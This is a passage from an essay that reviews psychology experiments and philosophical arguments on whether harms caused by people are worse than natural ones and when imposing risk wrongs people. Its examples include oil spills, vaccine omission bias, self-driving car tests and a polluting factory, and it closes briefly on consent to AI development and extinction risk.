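Other studies have found modest premiums. Jones-Lee and Loomes found in 1995 that people valued preventing a death on an underground railway about 1.5 times as highly as preventing one on the road, apparently because passengers have less choice and control. In 2000, Subramanian and Cropper found differences of about a factor of two or less, which they also linked to choice and control. Starr measured something slightly different, but these ratios are far below his factor of 1,000. Together, the studies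 seem to support a premium for involuntariness of somewhere between nothing and a factor of two or three, though it is quite uncertain whether this reflects considered judgment or passing fear.

### How bad people find extinction

Rheinberger and Treich reviewed 19 studies in which people chose between risks to life, and found that participants almost always preferred the more catastrophic option. People can evidently fear catastrophes without giving extra weight to deaths that happen all at once.

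For *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States about human extinction. In one American sample, 78% called extinction bad, and on average participants thought preventing it should take priority over other government spending, such as education and health care.

The main experiment used a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether the gap was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Anyone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad, because it also destroys the whole human future, should choose the gap between the second and third. Only 23% of the British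 participants and 19% of the Americans did.

The answers depended on how the researchers described the future. When they reminded British participants that survivors could recover and go on to a long future, 50% chose the second gap, and when they described that future as a utopia, 77% did. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. Among people who already considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86% chose the second gap without any prompting.

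None of these versions varied the cause of the deaths. Parfit's original comparison specified a nuclear war, but Schubert and colleagues replaced the war with "a catastrophe" because they saw no reason to say what kind. One participant might have pictured an asteroid and another a war. The answers show how much people think would be lost if humanity died out, but not whether they would think extinction worse if a government or a company caused it.

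## Experiments that change only the cause of a harm

Schubert and colleagues left the cause of their catastrophe open, but other researchers have varied the cause of a harm while keeping the harm the same. One group of participants might read that 500 seabirds died in oil from a damaged tanker, and another that 500 died in oil that seeped naturally from the seabed. If the first group thinks the deaths are worse, the number of birds can't be the reason. Surveys can rarely isolate the effect of the cause in this way. Nuclear power and earthquakes differ in size and familiarity as well as in cause, and Viscusi's respondents may have valued disaster deaths less because they thought the victims had chosen to live in dangerous places.

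### Oil spills and willingness to pay

*Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments on how people evaluate hazards. Participants judged the same outcome, such as the number of birds an oil spill killed, more negatively when humans had caused it than when nature had. Their feelings at the time fully mediated this effect, which means the cause made no detectable difference to their judgments once the researchers accounted for those feelings. Siegrist and Sütterlin conclude that feelings can bias decisions, and that people may therefore resist cost-benefit analyses, which give equally bad outcomes the same weight.

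But feelings can also respond to good reasons. People who are angry because a tanker's captain was drunk could produce the same statistical pattern as people who simply dislike industry. Siegrist and Sütterlin also found better evidence of bias. Participants who received identical information about risk still judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power. Both are human technologies, so participants' existing feelings about nuclear power seem to have influenced how they read the information, unless they doubted that it was complete.

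Other experiments measured willingness to pay instead of ratings. In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (1993), Kahneman, Ritov and colleagues asked people what they would pay to prevent or remedy threats to public health or the environment, and attributed the threats either to humans or to nature. People offered significantly more when the cause was human, but the difference was not large.

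*Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) describes a survey about migrating birds that drown in uncovered oil ponds. Different groups read that nets over the ponds would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and offered to pay an average of $80, $78 and $88 for them. The groups were probably reacting to the image of a bird soaked in oil, not to the number of birds. If so, people who offer more after a human-caused spill may be expressing disapproval of the spill without valuing each bird more.

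Disapproval can also lower the amount people offer to pay. Someone who blames an oil company may refuse to pay for the clean-up because they think the company should. *Linking Human Destruction of Nature to COVID-19 Increases Support for Wildlife Conservation* (2020) calls this a responsibility effect, in contrast to an outrage effect, which raises offers. A small difference in willingness to pay could therefore be the net result of two larger, opposing effects.

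### Lightning or a power line

In *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011) gave 185 people, mostly American undergraduates, ten pairs of misfortunes. Both misfortunes in a pair had the same outcome and, according to the instructions, the same severity, but one was mainly natural and the other mainly artificial. Participants said which they would prefer if one had to happen to them.

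| Outcome | Natural version | Artificial version | Preferred natural | No preference | Preferred artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe sunburn | Day at the beach | Tanning bed | 136 | 36 | 13 |
| Severe rash | Poison ivy | Formaldehyde | 131 | 42 | 9 |
| Broken leg | Hiking | Car accident | 125 | 30 | 30 |
| Town evacuation | Volcano | Power plant accident | 115 | 58 | 9 |
| Puncture wound | Dog bite | Stabbing | 114 | 42 | 26 |
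| Electrical burns | Lightning | Power line | 86 | 71 | 28 |
| Lung cancer | Genes | Smoking | 81 | 60 | 44 |
| 30 elderly people die | Heat wave | Carbon monoxide | 79 | 71 | 31 |
| Food poisoning | Organic restaurant | Fast food | 79 | 69 | 37 |
| Temporary paralysis | Dart frog | Nerve gas | 71 | 87 | 21 |

In every pair, significantly more people preferred the natural version than the artificial one. Across the ten pairs, 97 of the 185 participants individually showed a significant preference for natural causes, compared with about nine expected by chance. Nobody showed a significant preference for artificial causes.

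Fear explains only part of the preference for natural causes. Most participants found lightning scarier than the power line, by 127 to 27, yet those with a preference mostly chose lightning. Across all ten pairs, Rudski and colleagues still found a preference of about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale after adjusting for how scary, dangerous and bad each version seemed. They then asked another 91 people about responsibility and outrage. The artificial version provoked more outrage in seven pairs, but the preference for natural causes seemed to remain after adjusting for outrage too. This result is weak because it compares the averages of only ten scenarios and the outrage ratings came from different people.

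The pairs also differ in more than the cause. Sunburn produced one of the most lopsided results, even though the second group showed no difference in outrage and nobody forces either risk on the victim. Participants may be fond of natural things, or they may prefer a day at the beach to an hour in a tanning salon. Smoking is a voluntary risk, so people who would rather get lung cancer from their genes than from smoking may want to avoid blaming themselves.

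People can prefer to suffer one harm without judging the other to be more wrong. Participants thought the genetic cancer more unfair than the smoker's, by 174 to 3, but more of them still preferred the genetic cancer. Their preference for natural causes had almost no correlation with their ratings of unfairness (0.02). Rudski and colleagues did not ask which version seemed more immoral, though they say it would have been interesting to do so.

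### How bad the harm is and who is to blame

Böhm and Pfister (2015), in *The perceiver's social role and a risk's causal structure*, asked about consequences and morality separately. Their 270 participants read about three types of environmental risk: natural risks to people, human-made risks to people, and human-made risks to nature alone. They judged the risks from the point of view of a mayor, an expecting parent or an environmental activist.

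The cause substantially affected moral judgments. Participants attached more blame to human-made risks, felt more outrage about them and were more inclined to act aggressively towards whoever was responsible. Their evaluation of the consequences was generally stronger than their moral evaluation, but it varied less with the cause. This suggests that people can distinguish the badness of an outcome from the wrongness of causing it, at least when they record the two separately in a questionnaire. The role participants took mattered less than the cause.

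If so, Siegrist and Sütterlin's participants may have thought the human-caused bird deaths were no worse in themselves, and used the scale to express disapproval of the people who caused them. Research on juries makes this more plausible. Kahneman and colleagues report an experiment in which people rated a company's behaviour as equally outrageous whether the injury was mild or severe, although the severity did affect how harshly they wanted to punish the company.

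A pandemic would make a good test, since the same virus could spread from a bat or escape from a laboratory and kill the same number of people. The 2020 experiment on COVID-19 and conservation instead tested how different accounts of the pandemic's origin affect support for protecting wildlife. According to its title, linking the disease to human destruction of nature increased support for conservation policies. People who learn that habitat destruction helped start a pandemic have a practical reason to protect habitats, so their support doesn't show that they consider the deaths worse. An experiment on laboratory leaks would have the same problem if it measured only support for stricter laboratory rules.

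### Vaccines and omission bias

Vaccinating people reduces a natural hazard, the disease, but creates a new risk. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked participants to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu completely but might have fatal side effects. Participants marked each vaccine death rate, from 0 to 10 in 10,000, at which they would still vaccinate their own one-year-old. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would vaccinate at any rate up to 9. On average, the highest rate the 20 participants would accept was about 5.5, and it was 5.75 when they considered a law requiring vaccination.

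Ritov and Baron attribute this to omission bias, a tendency to prefer harm from not acting over equal or smaller harm from acting. They also changed how the vaccinated children would die.

| What happens to vaccinated children | Average limit for own child, deaths per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Side effects kill some of them | 5.5 |
| The vaccine gives some of them a fatal case of the flu | 5.2 |
| The vaccine fails and some of them die of the flu | 7.1 |
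| Side effects kill some children with high levels of a natural body chemical, for which no test is available | 3.2 |

Participants accepted more deaths when the vaccine failed than when it killed. Ten were more willing to vaccinate when the deaths came from vaccine failure, and only one was less willing. But they accepted no more deaths when the vaccine killed by giving children the flu than when it killed through side effects. They seem to have cared more about whether the vaccination caused the death than about whether the child died of a natural disease.

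A desire not to cause harm can't explain all of the reluctance, though. The limit for side effects was about 3.5 below 9. When the vaccine itself could kill nobody but sometimes failed, the limit was still about 1.9 below 9, so more than half of the shortfall remained. The answers about the body chemical are even harder to defend. The average limit fell to 3.2, although parents couldn't find out whether their child was at risk and the overall chance of death was the same.

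Ritov and Baron also describe an earlier experiment by Spranca, Minsk and Baron, in which a disease had a 20% chance of killing and the treatment had a 15% chance. In 13% of cases, participants refused the treatment because they did not want to be responsible for causing deaths. The effect was as strong when they imagined being the patient as when they imagined being a doctor or a public health official. Patients deciding for themselves impose no risk on anyone else, so respect for other people's consent can't explain their refusal.

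Real parents have given similar answers. KVNF (2015), a public radio station, described a study of the same imaginary flu in which parents who objected to the DPT vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, would accept on average at most 2.4 vaccine deaths per 10,000. Their distrust of real vaccines may explain their answers about the imaginary one, rather than the reverse.

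### Attempts to repeat the result

Connolly and Reb (2003) argued in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* that the earlier studies had used misleading measures. When they balanced the risks of disease and vaccine, a clear majority of both the 103 students and the 192 other adults chose to vaccinate. Participants seemed to choose the option they expected to regret less if it went badly, which led some to vaccinate and others not to. Few mentioned action or inaction when explaining their choices.

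Baron and Ritov responded in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* with a review of the dispute and new data. They also discussed Prentice and Koehler's suggestion that studies sometimes confuse omission bias with a bias towards what is normal. A parent who sees flu as an ordinary childhood illness and death from a vaccine as a freak event might prefer to risk the flu even if they had no objection to acting.

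The evidence is firmer for moral judgments than for vaccination choices. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated a well-known experiment with 313 Americans. A tennis player, John, wants an opponent to eat a salad dressing that will cause an allergic reaction before their match. In one version John recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when the opponent orders it. Each participant read only one version.

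Participants judged John's conduct more immoral when he recommended the dressing than when he stayed silent. The difference was 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, so the average person who read about the recommendation judged John more harshly than about two-thirds of those who read about the silence. John had the same motive in both versions, but participants still tended to see the recommendation as more intentional and more clearly the cause of the illness. People evidently fill in details that an experimenter meant to hold fixed.

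Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 21 samples from 13 articles and found an overall difference between action and inaction of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The difference was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. They found some signs that journals had favoured positive results, but the difference remained after most corrections for this.

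There is also some evidence that an illness doesn't seem more severe when a person's action causes it. In *No Evidence that Omission and Confirmation Biases Affect the Perception and Recall*, Jiménez, Tehrani and Mesoudi had 202 women imagine a one-year-old with symptoms that came either from a vaccine or from a disease it would have prevented. They found no evidence of omission bias in how severe the women thought the symptoms were.

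### Feelings about nature or judgments of blame

Many people think well of nature. Siegrist and Berthold (2024), in *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature*, surveyed 531 Germans, whose average agreement with the statement "What comes from nature cannot be bad in principle" was 4.2 out of 6. People with a more Romantic view of nature tended to see greater risks in general, and this link was stronger for human-made hazards than for natural ones. But the two groups of hazards differed in much more than their cause. The human-made ones were pesticides, preservatives, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food, while the natural ones included lightning and falls on mountain hikes. *Americans believe in the benevolence of nature* finds no net evidence that nature is benevolent, and points out that the world's deadliest poison, botulinum, is natural. People who rely on a general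 trust in nature will therefore sometimes misjudge danger.

Another explanation is that people consider who was to blame for a human-caused harm as well as how much was lost. In *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff gives the example of deaths in house fires. A fire may start because a rodent chewed through a wire, an electrician did careless work or an arsonist lit a match. The deaths are equally gruesome, but a society might reasonably want to stop the arsonists first, even if inspecting wires would save more lives for the same money. Wolff also distinguishes fear from outrage, since people can be outraged by a risk they don't face themselves.

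People may also be thinking about future harms. A company that saves money through carelessness and escapes punishment is likely to be careless again, whereas a natural oil seep doesn't respond to incentives. People who assume that human-caused harms are easier to prevent also have a reason to offer more money to prevent them. Neither assumption requires any special feeling about nature, though either could be wrong in a particular case.

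Feelings about nature are a good explanation for the sunburn answers and for some of the preference that Rudski and colleagues couldn't explain by fear. Blame fits Böhm and Pfister's results better, because the cause of a risk affected moral judgments more than evaluations of its consequences. It also fits the results of Yeung and colleagues, who found stronger effects for blame than for decisions. The vaccination studies are mixed. Participants distinguished between causing a death and failing to prevent one, but they also reacted to information that didn't change the child's chances.

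Ritov and Baron argue that favouring omissions is a mistake whenever acting would leave everyone safer. Suppose someone must either kill five members of a group or let ten die, with the victims determined by chance. Acting halves each member's risk, so every member would prefer it. Ritov and Baron reply to philosophers who defend a distinction between acts and omissions that their arguments rest on intuitions, and that the reliability of those intuitions is what is in dispute.

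This is a strong argument for vaccinating, but it doesn't apply to the factory without a filter. The fumes add to the residents' risk without protecting them from anything, so the residents would prefer the factory not to emit them. Someone could accept everything Ritov and Baron say about vaccines and still think the owners wrong the residents.

None of these experiments shows which judgment is correct. Even if blame fully explains why participants judge human and natural causes differently, the claim that a government should spend more to prevent a blameworthy death than an equally likely natural one still needs an argument. Imposing a risk on people may also be wrong for reasons the participants never considered, even if a fondness for nature explains their judgments.

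### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could describe four oil spills that each kill 500 seabirds:

- Oil seeps from the seabed without warning.
- A freak wave breaks up a well-run tanker.
- A drunk captain runs a tanker aground.
- Oil seeps from the seabed after a government ignores a warning and a cheap way to seal the leak.

Participants would learn in every case that the leak had stopped and that nothing like it could happen there again. They would rate separately how bad the birds' deaths were and how wrongly anyone had behaved. If feelings about nature explain the earlier results, the birds' deaths should seem worse after the freak wave than after the unexpected seep, although nobody was at fault in either case. If blame explains them, those two spills should get similar ratings, and participants should blame both the captain and the government. The researchers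 could then tell participants that another spill was likely, to see how much the prospect of repetition affects the ratings.

Each participant should read about only one spill, because comparisons can change the answers. Kahneman and colleagues asked visitors to a San Francisco museum about damage to coral reefs and about a cancer that affects elderly people. The reefs scored higher for importance when people rated the problem they saw first (3.78 against 3.24), but the cancer scored higher when they had already seen the other problem (4.26 against 3.62). Some participants should also read that 50,000 birds died, and others that 500 did. If the first group rated the deaths no worse than the second did, the question wasn't measuring how much people thought had been lost.

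## Arguments that imposing a risk wrongs people as nature cannot

Whether people are right to judge human and natural causes differently is a question for moral philosophy. Many philosophers who write about blame start from *Freedom and Resentment*, a 1962 lecture by P. F. Strawson. If a stranger treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you would normally resent only the contempt. Strawson thought that resentment is a response to the ill will or indifference people show us.

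A meteorite has no attitude towards the people it hits, so a survivor may be terrified or grief-stricken but has no one to resent. The meteorite has no duties either, so it can harm people but can't wrong them. The owners of the factory without a filter do have duties. They bear the residents no ill will, but care too little about the residents' lives to pay for the filter.

This explains why it makes sense to resent the owners, but not which duty they broke. The duty is hardest to identify when nobody gets hurt, and there is a 37% chance that the fumes will kill no one this year. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called a risk that never turns into harm a "pure risk". Anyone who thinks that imposing a risk is wrong in itself has to explain what is wrong with imposing a pure risk.

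### A right not to be put at risk

Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes someone, A, who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour, B. The chamber turns out to be empty and B never learns what happened. Yet no amount of amusement could justify what A did, a bystander could have used force to stop it, and a court could fairly punish it. These are typical signs that someone has infringed a right, and there is a simple argument that A did:

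1. Everyone has a right that others not expose them to a risk of harm.
2. A exposed B to a risk of death.
3. So A infringed B's right, although B came to no harm.

The factory's owners infringe the same right. The meteorite doesn't, because a right is a claim on how other people behave.

Almost everything people do exposes someone to some risk. Making toast might start a fire that kills a neighbour, even if the chance is only one in billions. If everyone had a right against every risk, it seems nobody would be allowed to make toast or drive to work. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

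Limiting the right to risks above a threshold, such as 1 in 500,000, would exclude some outrageous acts. Suppose A puts one bullet in one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires it at B. The act is outrageous even though the chance of killing B, 1 in 600,000, is below the threshold.

A threshold also lets people avoid infringing anyone's right by spreading a risk across more people. Smith borrows an example from the philosopher David McCarthy, in which someone has to get rid of a toxic chemical. Dumping it in a pond would give one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. Dumping it in a river would give a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance each. If the threshold lies between those figures, only dumping it in the pond would infringe anyone's right, although dumping it in the river would have a 63% chance of harming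 at least one person. The factory's owners would likewise infringe no one's right, simply because they had spread the risk across so many people.

McCarthy therefore keeps the right against every risk, however small, but thinks good enough reasons can outweigh it. A dying person may take someone else's medicine without permission if there is no time to ask. This infringes the owner's right but is justified. In the same way, making toast would infringe the neighbours' rights and still be permissible. Smith objects that a right can't be worth much if wanting toast is enough to outweigh it.

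McCarthy also has to explain why making toast is permissible when roulette with 100,000 revolvers is not. He answers that the roulette player intends to impose the risk. But suppose A's toaster is broken and someone offers A a slice of toast for playing this version of roulette on B. A wants only the toast, yet playing is hardly any better than in the original case. Conversely, someone who makes toast purely to put a neighbour in slight danger has an ugly motive, but the neighbour couldn't reasonably break the toast-maker's fingers to prevent it.

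Smith's own solution is to measure risk by something other than probability. Any particular set of winning lottery numbers is very improbable, yet it needs no explanation, because some numbers had to come up. The bullet likewise had to be in some chamber, and if B dies, nobody needs to ask how that could have happened. If B dies because A made toast, people will want to know what was wrong with the wiring and why nobody put out the fire. Smith calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it needs this kind of explanation. The "normic" risk of a harm is high when the harm would be a normal result of the action, whatever its probability. Smith proposes that people have a right only against high normic risks, which would forbid A to play roulette with any number of revolvers but allow A to make toast.

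If the dose of a factory's fumes naturally varies from resident to resident and the highest doses kill, a death needs no special explanation. The factory's owners then infringe the rights of all one million residents, including those who stay healthy. If the factory has a filter, an alarm and a backup, and someone can die only when all three fail, the owners may infringe nobody's rights.

Smith accepts that, on this view, dumping the chemical would infringe no one's right if a high fence and the threat of prosecution kept people away from the river. Anyone harmed would have had to climb the fence, so the normic risk to each person is low. This holds even if so many people live downstream that there is a 63% chance of harming someone. Smith admits that some readers will balk at this, and they have a good reason to. A company that expects a death can hardly excuse itself by saying that each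 possible death would be surprising. Smith mentions that people might also have a right against high probabilities of harm, but dumping the chemical wouldn't infringe that right either, since each person's probability of harm is still one in a million.

*Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) argues instead that people have a right that others not expose them to a risk of relevant harm without sufficient reason. They also have a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. On Steigleder's view, forbidding some risks in general would take away too much freedom, while permitting others in general would do too much damage to well-being. Toast presumably belongs with the first kind and toxic fumes with the second. This view gives sensible answers, but much depends on what counts as a sufficient reason.

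A pure risk may also do nothing to the person exposed. Steigleder recounts an argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry about a workplace toxin that makes about a quarter of exposed men ill. If the illness depends on their bodies, each man either has the vulnerable constitution or doesn't. The 25% describes the group and our ignorance about its members, not something that happens to each man. Perry concludes that a risk is not itself a harm. But people have an interest in the security of their health as well as in their health, and Perry thinks imposing a risk can infringe a right based on that interest in security. The factory's owners could not have known which residents would cope with the fumes, so they risked the health of all of them.

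Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that some risks are themselves harms. On this view, someone who raises another person's chance of injury in order to injure them denies that person's moral status, and so damages their interest in dignity even if the plan fails. Placani defends this only for people who want the harm to happen. The argument covers a poisoner whose victim never drinks the poison, but not someone who imposes a risk and would be relieved to hear that nobody had died.

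### Traps on the path

John Oberdiek, a philosopher of law, bases the wrong on autonomy. Rowe (2021), in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm*, illustrates the idea with Beth, who sets a trap on a path that Adam might take. Adam may never step in it, but the path no longer offers him safe passage. The argument runs as follows:

1. To be autonomous, people need enough acceptable options from which to shape their lives.
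2. Imposing a risk on someone can make an option unsafe, even if the harm never occurs.
3. People have authority over their own lives, and someone who closes off their safe options acts as if that authority belonged to someone else.
4. So imposing a risk can wrong people whom it never injures.

The contrast with nature depends on the premise about authority. A landslide can make the path as dangerous as Beth's trap does, so Adam loses the same safe option either way. But with a landslide, nobody decides for Adam which paths will be safe. The philosopher Maria Paola Ferretti puts more weight on the number of options people lose. Her approach makes it harder to distinguish traps from landslides, unless one adds, as some liberal philosophers do, that only other people can make someone unfree.

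Suppose Adam walks down the path, misses the trap by an inch and never finds out. In a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the law professor Anthony Sebok doubted that the trap had reduced Adam's autonomy. Oberdiek answers that the trap affects Adam's "normative life" even though it leaves his body and experience untouched. This is plausible if it means that Adam was entitled to a safe path and didn't have one. But then the entitlement explains the wrong, and the reduction in Adam's options adds little, especially since the sleeping victim of Russian roulette wasn't choosing between options.

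The argument is stronger for risks that people know about and can't avoid. Oberdiek doesn't think every risk matters in this way, and a trap in a remote forest may make no real difference to anyone's choices. But people who live near the factory have to breathe the local air, so their only safe option may be to leave town.

### Unchecked power

In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at the self-driving cars Google was testing on their streets and slashed the cars' tyres. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his parents complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be "part of their beta test". *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) also describes cleaners in San Francisco who complained in March 2020 that contractors had sent them into Amazon offices used by people with the coronavirus. Nobody had warned the cleaners, though Amazon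 took great care to inform and protect its technical and finance staff.

Maheshwari and Nyholm think the boy's family and the cleaners had a similar complaint, which they explain with the republican theory of freedom. This theory, which has nothing to do with the American party, holds that people are unfree when they live at someone else's mercy. An enslaved person with a kind master may be able to do almost anything, but the master could change that tomorrow. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this condition domination. Applied to risk, the argument is:

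1. People are dominated when someone else can interfere with their choices at will and with impunity.
2. Those with unchecked power to expose others to danger can interfere with their choices in this way.
3. Domination wrongs people even if the dominating party never injures them.
4. So exposing people to danger through unchecked power wrongs them even if no one gets hurt.

This view can explain how a pure risk wrongs someone, because it locates the wrong in the relationship. It also explains why people exposed to a risk want more than an assurance that it is small. According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, companies had moved their tests from California to Arizona to avoid stricter rules, and residents had no part in the decision to allow them. Someone who depends on a company's goodwill may have to keep watching for new dangers, or stay on good terms with a boss who can impose them. Natural hazards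 such as meteorites don't create that need to stay on good terms with anyone. A town exposed to river flooding isn't dominated, although it might be if a single official could open the floodgates at will.

Throwing a frisbee in a park also puts strangers at slight risk without their consent. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that such activities may involve a little domination, which is a reason against them, but that the benefits often outweigh it. McCarthy gives a similar answer about toast. They also concede that the theory doesn't explain every case. It is wrong to play Russian roulette on a sleeping dog, or for a parent to smoke around a baby, but hardly because these acts deprive the dog or the baby of republican freedom.

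Domination also explains only part of the complaint against the factory. If the owners fitted a filter but could remove it whenever they liked, the residents would breathe clean air but still be dominated. If a strict regulator allowed the fumes after hearing every resident's objections, there would be much less domination but just as many expected deaths. The residents have reason to object to both the owners' power and the fumes.

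### One in a million, ten million times

Contractualists compare people's objections to a principle one at a time and don't add them together, so the slight discomfort of ten million people can't justify killing one person. For an imposed risk, the argument is:

1. An act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject.
2. People can reasonably reject a principle that burdens them more than any alternative would burden anyone else.
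3. Letting the owners release the fumes burdens a resident more than requiring a filter would burden an owner.
4. So releasing the fumes is wrong.

The difficult premise is the comparison of burdens. Contractualists disagree about whether to count a resident's burden as a one-in-a-million chance of death or as the death of whichever resident turns out to be unlucky.

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of ten million people who live under flight paths but never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance, over a lifetime, of severe injury from falling debris, so about ten of them will be injured. Ex ante contractualists judge a principle by people's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt, while ex post contractualists judge it from the position people can expect to be in afterwards.

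| | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Burden on someone under a flight path if planes fly | A one-in-a-million chance of severe injury | Severe injury, for someone not yet identified |
| Burden on a would-be passenger if they don't | No air travel | No air travel |
| Verdict | Allow flights | Ban flights, unless victims receive enough compensation |

The ex post view seems too strict, since many everyday activities will eventually injure someone. Endörfer replies that compensation can often solve this problem. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for an injury. If every victim receives that sum, no victim bears a heavier burden than people would bear by losing air travel, so flights can go ahead.

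A one-in-a-million chance of receiving $500,000 is worth 50 cents in expectation, so a resident who cares only about expected value would rather have a dollar in cash. On the ex ante view, Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm to falling debris, could then be told that a dollar paid beforehand was full compensation. Endörfer considers this callous. Jeb's neighbours might help him out of charity, but if their duty to help were generous enough to restore his position, the same help would make flights acceptable on the ex post view as well.

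Though it is meant to protect individuals, the ex ante view would also let the factory's sole owner save $100,000 by not installing a filter that would prevent one expected death. If a statistical life is worth $7 million, a one-in-a-million risk of death is a burden of $7 to each resident. The owner's burden of $100,000 is far greater than any single resident's, and contractualists don't add up the residents' burdens, which total $7 million.

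Rahul Kumar, who defends the ex ante view, would require the owner to take due care. One argument for this is that people can reject a risk when a safer method offers a similar benefit. But the filter costs money, so the owner could reply that the benefit isn't similar. Kumar can also say that a resident may legitimately expect others to keep risks within acceptable limits, as pedestrians expect of drivers. A drunk driver who misses a pedestrian has still taken that person's life into his hands. This explains well why a pure risk wrongs someone, but it relies on a separate account of which limits are acceptable.

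Ex post contractualists can condemn the factory more easily, because someone will probably die, death outweighs the cost of a filter, and no payment can compensate the victim. Endörfer says that a harm is foreseeable, and so counts in full, when the probability that someone suffers it is close to one. He thinks this happens when each of *n* people faces a risk of about 1 in *n*. The factory meets that condition exactly, but if the residents' risks are independent, the chance of at least one death is 63%, which isn't very close to one. So whether the factory is a borderline case depends on which version of the test one uses.

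Compensating people for their injuries doesn't always make it permissible to put them at risk. Endörfer imagines someone who loads five bullets into a six-chambered gun, fires it at strangers' legs and pays in full for any injuries. This would still be wrong, because people have reasons to reject such treatment apart from the cost of the injury. The same reasons could explain why Russian roulette wrongs a victim who survives.

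### A fair exchange of risks

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right against exposure to risk and asks when others may override it. The answer is roughly this:

1. Everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, though it can be overridden.
2. It is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.
3. Exposure outside such a system wrongs the person, whether or not they come to harm.

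Each driver, for example, endangers the others and gains from the same freedom to drive. Aaron James, another contractualist, gives the example of ambulances that run red lights. They put everyone on the road in danger, but each of those people may one day need to reach a hospital quickly. Legal theorists use a related idea when they single out nonreciprocal risks, which one party imposes on others without facing comparable risks from them.

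The factory without a filter fails Hansson's test, because its owners keep the savings and the residents get only the fumes. Air travel fails it for Jeb, who never flies, unless he gains from it in some other way. The test doesn't apply to a meteorite, because the risk isn't part of an exchange and nobody has taken an unfair share of the benefits.

Hansson's proposal allows ordinary activities that carry risk without treating the right as trivial, because people get something in return for accepting the risk. But the result depends on how broadly the system is defined. The factory's owners could point out that their neighbours live longer than people did before industry, partly because of factories. Under such a broad definition, a polluter could count hospitals and clean water among the benefits it gives residents. It seems fairer to ask whether residents are better off with this kind of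 pollution than they would be if the same industry used filters.

Maheshwari and Nyholm would add that the system must not involve domination. An employer might expose cleaners to a virus, pay them enough to leave them better off overall, and still decide alone which dangers they face. Higher pay would not reduce the employer's power, but giving the cleaners a say over their working conditions and a way to challenge decisions would.

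### Who has to consent

All five arguments allow for consent. Placani notes the old legal maxim that no injury is done to the willing, provided they agree freely and know what they are agreeing to. If all the residents near the factory had signed an informed agreement in return for a share of the savings, most of their complaints would disappear. The philosophical difficulty is what to do when some residents refuse or cannot be asked.

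Actual consent is the clearest kind, but requiring it from everyone would give each person a veto. If each of a million residents independently had a 99.999% chance of agreeing to a useful project, the chance that all of them would agree would be about 1 in 22,000. Anyone who realised their signature was indispensable could also demand an enormous payment for it. A veto wouldn't make everyone safer, either. If one person could stop ambulances from running red lights, some patients who had never agreed to wait would die.

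Staying in the factory town doesn't always show that a resident consents to the fumes. Some residents, like the tenant on the flood plain, can't afford to live anywhere else, and infants don't choose where to live.

Even people who agree to a risk may not know what they are accepting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the known failure rate of an established component with experts' estimates for a new one. Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that the chance that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk for a non-expert. A resident who hears "one in a million" is trusting the estimate as well as accepting the odds. The owners could therefore obtain the resident's signature honestly without the consent being very well informed.

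Hypothetical consent is what reasonable people would agree to if asked. Doctors rely on something like it when they operate on an unconscious patient. It avoids the veto problem because stubborn or greedy refusals no longer count. But the philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. If you would have sold me your bicycle yesterday for $100, I still can't take it today and leave the money. Hypothetical consent is better understood as evidence that the terms are fair, which is what contractualists and Hansson were trying to establish, and it doesn't give the owners the residents' permission.

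Collective consent comes from a vote or an elected government. It lets projects go ahead despite some refusals, and gives those who lose a chance to argue and vote again. Modern societies could hardly build a railway without it. But a majority can also vote to put an incinerator in a minority's neighbourhood. Arizona's elected officials allowed the self-driving cars, but the families on the test routes had no real say. A vote makes a risk more legitimate when the voters share the danger and can later change their minds, and when some limits protect the minority.

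Those conditions are hardest to meet when a risk crosses borders. People downwind in another country have no vote, and neither do people who aren't yet born. Consent to AI development raises both problems on the largest scale. A government's approval may make a risk legal within its territory, but the government can't waive a foreigner's claim against being put at risk.

### When the risk is extinction

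Most of these complaints are stronger when everyone is in danger. Nobody can move away from a risk of human extinction, and if it happened, no one would be left to punish those responsible or to receive compensation.

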